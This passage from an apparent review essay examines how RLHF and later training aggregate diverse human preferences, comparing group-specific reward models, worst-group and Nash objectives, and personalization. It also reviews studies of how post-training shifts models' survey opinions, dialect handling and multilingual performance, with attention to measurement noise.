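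Some people may like both answers, or neither. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that it is unclear what pooled judgements measure when several answers are acceptable. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain reveals how common this is, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that also calls for a third option. In simulations with 512 anonymous choices per question, adding a few dozen repeated choices and chances to abstain helped to distinguish noise that can be averaged away, disagreement that calls for different answers, and questions on which the model should ask for more information. Neither addition was enough alone. The simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so real annotators would probably need more.

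Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context in ordinary comparisons by training reward models that output a range of scores for each answer. Their data came from annotators who had judged either how helpful or how harmless an answer was. In models trained on one kind of judgement, the answers explained 77–89% of the variation in scores. In models trained on both kinds, this fell to 53%. Developers can use the method to detect that something is missing, but not to determine whether the cause is a stable group.

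### Where scarcity returns

If developers know each annotator's group and give each group its own reward model, they must estimate the minority's choice rate of 0.1 from the minority's comparisons alone. With n comparisons, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/n), which is 0.06 for 25 comparisons and 0.006 for 2,500.

Even 25 comparisons would almost always show that this group prefers B. Closer preferences take far more data to detect. If the group chose A 45% of the time, a majority of 25 comparisons would wrongly favor A about three times in ten. Few questions receive even 25 comparisons from a small group, so a reward model for that group has to generalize from one question to another.

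*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) distinguishes a statistical minority, which is few in number, from a reward minority, which is the group the model serves worst, whatever its size. Chakraborty and colleagues had proposed training a separate reward model for each group and then maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the Chakraborty group's experiments, in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority.

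Their alternative uses a layer that all groups train together and a small part for each group. Everyone's data improves the shared layer, but only a group's own data improves its part, as in the error formula of Rolf and colleagues. They compared the two methods on new film reviews and on school mathematics, using simulated annotators with known preferences. For film reviews, the minority cared mostly about positivity and partly about brevity, while the majority cared only about brevity. For mathematics, the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations and the majority wanted brief ones, and both cared a little about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score.

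| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The bottom row comes closest to unlimited data, because the model trained on the true preferences instead of an estimate. For reviews, when the minority's share was 1%, separate reward models left the minority 0.218 below this level. Raising the share to 20% closed 38% of the shortfall. Sharing a layer closed 44% of it without any more minority data, so the better design helped slightly more than a twentyfold increase in the minority's share.

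The mathematics results are harder to interpret. With separate reward models, the minority did worse at a 5% share than at 1%, and with the shared layer its score fell as its share grew. A shortage of data would produce neither pattern. Results probably vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of error. Separate models also did better than the shared layer at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the shared layer pulls the minority's scores towards the majority's once the minority has enough data of its own.

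Mukherjee and colleagues also derive a bound in which the error for every group shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. This bound looks too optimistic for very small groups, since the ways a group's preferences differ from everyone else's can be learned only from that group's own comparisons.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of averaging. They simulated 60 annotators who made 971 comparisons. A third of the annotators preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of new annotators' choices. When the researchers sorted annotators into three clusters and trained a reward model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

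The paper labels one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three had 20 members, so the result could come from conflict between the groups but not from being outnumbered. The size of the improvement is also doubtful. The single model did worse than guessing, and it had 768 inputs but only about 730 training comparisons, so it may have suffered from scarce data as well as from averaging. The clusters also appear to depend on which answers each annotator preferred. If the researchers sorted the test annotators the same way, the separate models had information about the test choices that the single model lacked. The study is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence of how much averaging matters in real RLHF.

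### Changing the objective

Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group protects even a small minority, but it can't remove a direct conflict between groups. In the worked example, it leads to the same 50/50 split as weighting the groups equally, because any move towards one answer makes the other group worse off. It helps more when both groups would accept a third answer that maximizing a pooled reward would not have selected.

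It also requires developers to decide which group is worst off. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores within a group, so developers must choose a common scale before they can compare groups. When groups are almost equally badly served, telling which is worse off takes a lot of data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons that guarantees a good result can grow with the inverse fourth power of the difference between the groups, so halving the difference can require 16 times as many comparisons.

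A second approach keeps one policy for everyone but changes the voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this method's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is the smallest possible for a single policy, and that standard RLHF can do much worse. But this guarantee is for the whole population. With only two answers, the method would always give A, and the minority would be no better off.

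*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups. The model takes the user's groups as input, and training requires only one comparison from each person. The total number of people required grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. If that group makes up 1% of users, the total sample must be 30 times as large as if it made up 30%, although the number of people needed from the group itself is about the same.

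One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning, the best single option for the worst-served group would have given its members 1.28 times the satisfaction they got. With the new method, the ratio was 1.08. Coffee is a much easier case than values, because there were only four options and what one person drinks doesn't harm anyone else.

The algorithm that optimizes the language model may also treat groups unequally. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the sample's average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this comparison favours preferences that are common or easy to satisfy. They instead compare each answer with past scores for users with similar preferences.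 In a test where a model had to pick which of four films a user would watch next, this raised accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%. That figure is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much smaller groups gained.

### Personal answers or one standard

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that models that learn what each user prefers would serve minorities better without serving anyone else worse. In the worked example, that is true only if the model reliably identifies each user's group. If it is right 80% of the time, users in each group get the answer they would have chosen in 74% of cases. That is 64 points higher for the minority than if the model always gave A, but 16 points lower for the majority. Below 70% accuracy, the average user would be better off if the model always gave A.

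Group membership also only roughly predicts what a person wants. If the minority's choice rate of 0.1 means one member in ten always prefers A, a model that gives B to the whole group will fail that member every time. Learning from individuals avoids this, but few people will make even 25 comparisons for a chatbot. Gârbacea answers that a model can adapt from a few examples, and cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a test of personalized language tasks. These results are encouraging for style, but they are weak evidence that the approach works for moral or political questions.

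She takes the risks of personalization seriously. A model that knows a user's values could exploit them, or show the user only opinions they already agree with. It could also infer sensitive facts, such as health problems or political views, from seemingly harmless preferences. Groups that face discrimination have the most to fear from such inferences, and Hofmann and colleagues found that models can apply damaging stereotypes to people based on dialect alone.

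The strongest argument for one shared standard is accountability. If a model treats everyone alike, auditors can test it and users know they can expect equal treatment. With millions of personal versions, it would be harder to notice that one group was getting worse medical advice. A shared standard also gives people who disagree a common set of facts to argue about.

Gârbacea proposes personalizing within limits. Factual accuracy and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone, tone and level of detail would adapt freely, and value-laden topics would need extra safeguards. This division is sensible for most requests, but people also disagree about where the limits belong. Some groups dispute whether a joke about a prophet is a matter of taste or a harm to others. Giving each user their preferred answer doesn't settle the dispute, because the joke affects people who never asked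 for it. Developers would still have to combine conflicting judgements into one rule, with all the problems of the pooled score.

Current preference data is poorly suited to that task. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that comparisons don't let annotators separate their personal preferences from their view of the public good. Someone may enjoy blunt political answers and still think a public chatbot should be neutral. If developers asked about both, they could use people's personal preferences to personalize a model and their views of the public good to decide what should be the same for everyone.

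## Cultures and values before and after preference training

Preference training that pools everyone's judgements should favour the majority, but real assistants also go through other training, often on data that developers keep private. Researchers can measure the combined effect by comparing an assistant with the base model it was built from. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in how they treat a group comes from the later training. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 in this way in their work on dialect.

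The design rules out a shortage of pretraining text as the cause of a change, but the data used in later training could still be scarce. That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, and continues with preference training. Researchers who have only the first and last versions of the model can't tell which stage caused a change.

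The test may also differ between the two versions. Assistants use a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and base models have none. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduced this problem by using the same phrasing for both models, while keeping the tuned model's template. The components that carry a user's stated opinion were already present in the base model, and later training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest (from 0.051 to 0.116). Assistants may also refuse to answer, and a study that leaves out refusals compares only the remaining answers.

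### Survey opinions in 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For each of 60 demographic groups, they then calculated

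score = average of 1 − W/(N − 1),

where N is the number of answers to a question and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which one set of answers must move to match the other. A perfect match scores 1.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
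| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

OpenAI's tuned model matched all of these groups less well than its base model did, but the match worsened least for liberal and wealthy people. AI21's tuned model stayed close to its base models. The OpenAI pair is an imperfect test of tuning, because the companies described their models incompletely and the two models may differ in other ways.

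OpenAI reported that its annotators included almost nobody aged 65 or over, and the tuned models matched this age group poorly. But the base models also matched it poorly, so a lack of older annotators can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the general decline arose because text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.9, even if it has learned nothing about the issue. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the model with exaggerated versions of each group's opinions, and found that it came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. Telling models to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the differences between groups remained.

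### Where the 99% figure comes from

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) write in a position paper, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, that a recent study found RLHF models give majority opinions a probability of over 99%, but they cite no study for the figure. Elsewhere, they cite the Qwen3 technical report for a similar claim, that RLHF amplifies majority viewpoints.

The most likely source is a much narrower result for text-davinci-003. It concerns one model, whose behaviour stood out among the nine. The probability is for an answer letter in a multiple-choice question, after removing refusals, so it doesn't describe what the model would write in a conversation. The model also didn't always favour the majority's option. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of its over 99% approval for Joe Biden, which they call a caricature of liberal opinion. It matched the whole population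 less well than davinci did.

Newer models can be just as rigid. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 20 of the same survey questions, each in the role of five different people, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations it gave the same answer every time. A real person would also mostly repeat an answer, so this alone doesn't show a problem. But when the target was to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the model gave the first answer in all 200 attempts.

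Such a model may still have learned how opinion is divided. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the percentages models gave when asked to describe opinion were closer to human surveys than the probabilities of their own answers were. A concentrated answer is therefore poor evidence that training erased the minority's view. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the best average match with an international values survey (0.86), ahead of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, although every model's score varied significantly between countries.

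### Dialects, languages and countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was the first broad comparison outside American opinion. It tested nine versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. Its pairs were cleaner because the models were open and had public intermediate versions.

In the dialect test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Mistral's base model named the word correctly about 8% of the time in each dialect. The table shows the gain in percentage points from two versions of supervised fine-tuning.

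| Fine-tuned model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1, and preference training changed it much less. Ryan and colleagues conclude that later training creates the disparity. That training may partly reveal a disparity that was already there, because a base model that gets 8% of the words right can hardly do the task in any dialect. Showing the base model several solved games first would make the comparison fairer.

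The language results show how data scarcity can return after pretraining. On reading comprehension, tuned models improved in most of nine languages and never got significantly worse. On a harder test that required copying the answer from a passage, results depended on the fine-tuning data. Tülu, whose supposedly English data was 13.1% other languages, improved in six languages. Zephyr, whose data was 99.9% English, declined significantly in six. All four assistants got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. Tülu's data had 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. The Bengali text used in pretraining hadn't changed, so a developer could try to repair this loss with Bengali instructions before collecting more Bengali web pages.

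To measure agreement on opinions, Ryan and colleagues compared Llama 2's answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2 agreed with Americans more than with Jordanians by 0.3 points out of 100 before tuning and 4.5 points after. The difference rose from 1.4 to 3.1 points for China and from −2.5 (closer agreement with Nigerians) to 3.5 for Nigeria. It did not change significantly for Germany or Australia.

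They also tested the reward model used to train Starling, another assistant. They gave it answers to 554 opinion questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and it ranked 99.4% of other countries below the United States. This figure is easy to confuse with the other one, but it is a share of countries (about 179 out of 180), not a probability. The reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views in a 2017 poll. But a bias in a reward model doesn't always reach the assistant. Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did, perhaps because such questions seldom came up in training.

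### Which stage changes the values

In the dialect test, supervised fine-tuning mattered more than preference training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found the same for opinions in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tracked how often the models' free-form answers to 550 questions supported, opposed or stayed neutral on issues such as immigration.

One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Most of this change happened in the first tenth of training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the same model became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model picked up GPT-3.5's tendency toward neutrality, since GPT-3.5 generated the answers in WildChat. If so, an assistant's values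 can come from another company's assistant rather than its own annotators.

The researchers conclude that preference training with standard data changes values little because the preferred and rejected answers usually express the same values. This fits the DPO results, where no share moved by more than 13 points. But with two other algorithms, support on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. When they built data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training reshaped the model, and the result depended on the algorithm.

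Different developers' training also shifts models' values in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a person's own preference or the cultural norm first. Tuning moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. Attributing a value shift to "RLHF" in general is therefore too crude.

### Training on known mixtures of opinion

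The most direct evidence comes from researchers who choose whose opinions go into the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models on answers of which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% came from the first group, and calculated

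agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match each group's majority. If 70% of the data reflects the first group and agreement is above 0.7, the training has amplified the imbalance.

Training amplified the lean in the data on the trained questions with every method. Counting only a model's top answer could produce this effect by itself, since a 70% lean on each question would count as 100%. But the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction but less. When models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to the mixture in the data.

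The training method mattered more than the choice of model or groups. Training paths that ended in group relative policy optimization amplified least, while supervised fine-tuning and paths that ended in direct preference optimization amplified more. The data was the same, so these differences come from the training pipeline.

Balanced data doesn't always undo a model's existing preference. Liu and colleagues trained models to favour one party and then trained them further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored equal agreement with both parties when the new data was roughly balanced, with 40–60% from each side. With DPO, balanced data left models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training paths that used group relative policy optimization could not restore balance with any mixture. A developer who collected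 as many minority judgements as majority ones at this stage might see almost no change, and could wrongly conclude that the minority's values were hard to learn.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A model's default lean does less harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. At the start, the models could take either side when instructed. As training continued, they chose the trained side by default and became less able to take the other when instructed. This also happened on topics left out of training and, later on, in free-form answers.

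The researchers then asked models which of two answers expressed a given value. When a model could no longer take the other side of a question, it usually could no longer identify that side's answer either, so refusal explains only a small part of the failure. After brief training on these identification questions, Llama-3.1 went from near zero to over 90% on both tasks and largely kept its default. So little training is unlikely to have taught the values from scratch, which suggests the model still had the knowledge but couldn't use it. However, the two tasks had similar wording, so the model may partly have learned how to handle the prompt. Real training is also much less one-sided than the training in these experiments.

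Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers set a target share for each view. With a penalty for missing the target, the best policy expresses a view with probability proportional to

p^(1−α) × q^α,

where p is the view's share under ordinary RLHF, q is its target share, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If RLHF leaves a minority view at 0.1% and the target is 30%, α = 0.5 raises it only to 2%, and α = 0.9 raises it to 19%. A weak penalty therefore does little once a view has nearly disappeared. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved models closer to their targets.

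### Language skill and speakers' values

If models got their values mainly from the text in each language, those better at Danish should agree more closely with Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Without naming a country, they asked three Gemma models and three OpenAI models to imagine surveying random people on a topic, then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share in real surveys.

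In the Gemma models, greater skill in a language went with closer agreement with its speakers in all four languages. In the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, while the link was not significant in Portuguese or Danish and was negative in Dutch. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models agreed more with Americans than with Dutch speakers. Three leaned the same way in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Three models per family are too few to establish a trend, and all six were assistants, so the study doesn't show whether the American lean came from pretraining or later training.

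The best predictor of agreement was consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers were when the researchers repeated a question in other words. Models were less consistent than human samples, especially outside English. Random variation lowers a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model's reliability × survey's reliability).

If the survey's reliability is 0.75 and the model's is 0.3, a model with exactly the right underlying values would show an agreement of only 0.47 with the survey. If the model's reliability in another language is 0.15, the agreement would be 0.34. The highest agreement Rystrøm and colleagues observed was about 0.4, so noise may account for much of the shortfall and some of the differences between languages. Erratic answers still serve speakers badly, but collecting text about their values would not be the obvious way to fix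 them.

### Which findings survive the noise

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five assistants 180 survey questions to measure the effect of trivial changes in format. They reversed the order of the options and asked for the answer's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

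The available options also affect a model's answers. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when the model had to choose, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time. A preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose isn't evidence of a settled view, though it could still matter in tasks that have no neutral option.

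*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the order of options dominated base models' answers and that, after correcting for this, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options whatever the question. Such a model looks most like whichever group is most evenly divided. The finding that base models resembled moderate, poorer Americans is therefore doubtful. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options, but shuffling doesn't solve this problem. The same doubt applies to the shift from Nigerian to American opinion, because Llama 2's apparent agreement with Nigerians may only have reflected how evenly it spread its answers.

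The evidence for text-davinci-003's liberal lean is stronger, since its answers were far from evenly spread and the result held when the options were shuffled. The finding that models tend to concentrate on one answer also holds, although a model can concentrate equally strongly on different answers in different formats. Dierking and colleagues' results are stronger still, because they averaged over both option orders and controlled the training themselves. Option order can't explain the changes Bhatia and colleagues found in free-form answers. The dialect and reading tests avoid the problem of measuring opinions because they have right answers.

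Even a consistent change on a questionnaire may not carry over to other behaviour. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), tuned models scored higher than their base models on traits such as benevolence in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale. On the paper's alternative measure, the same traits rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and the average change was zero.
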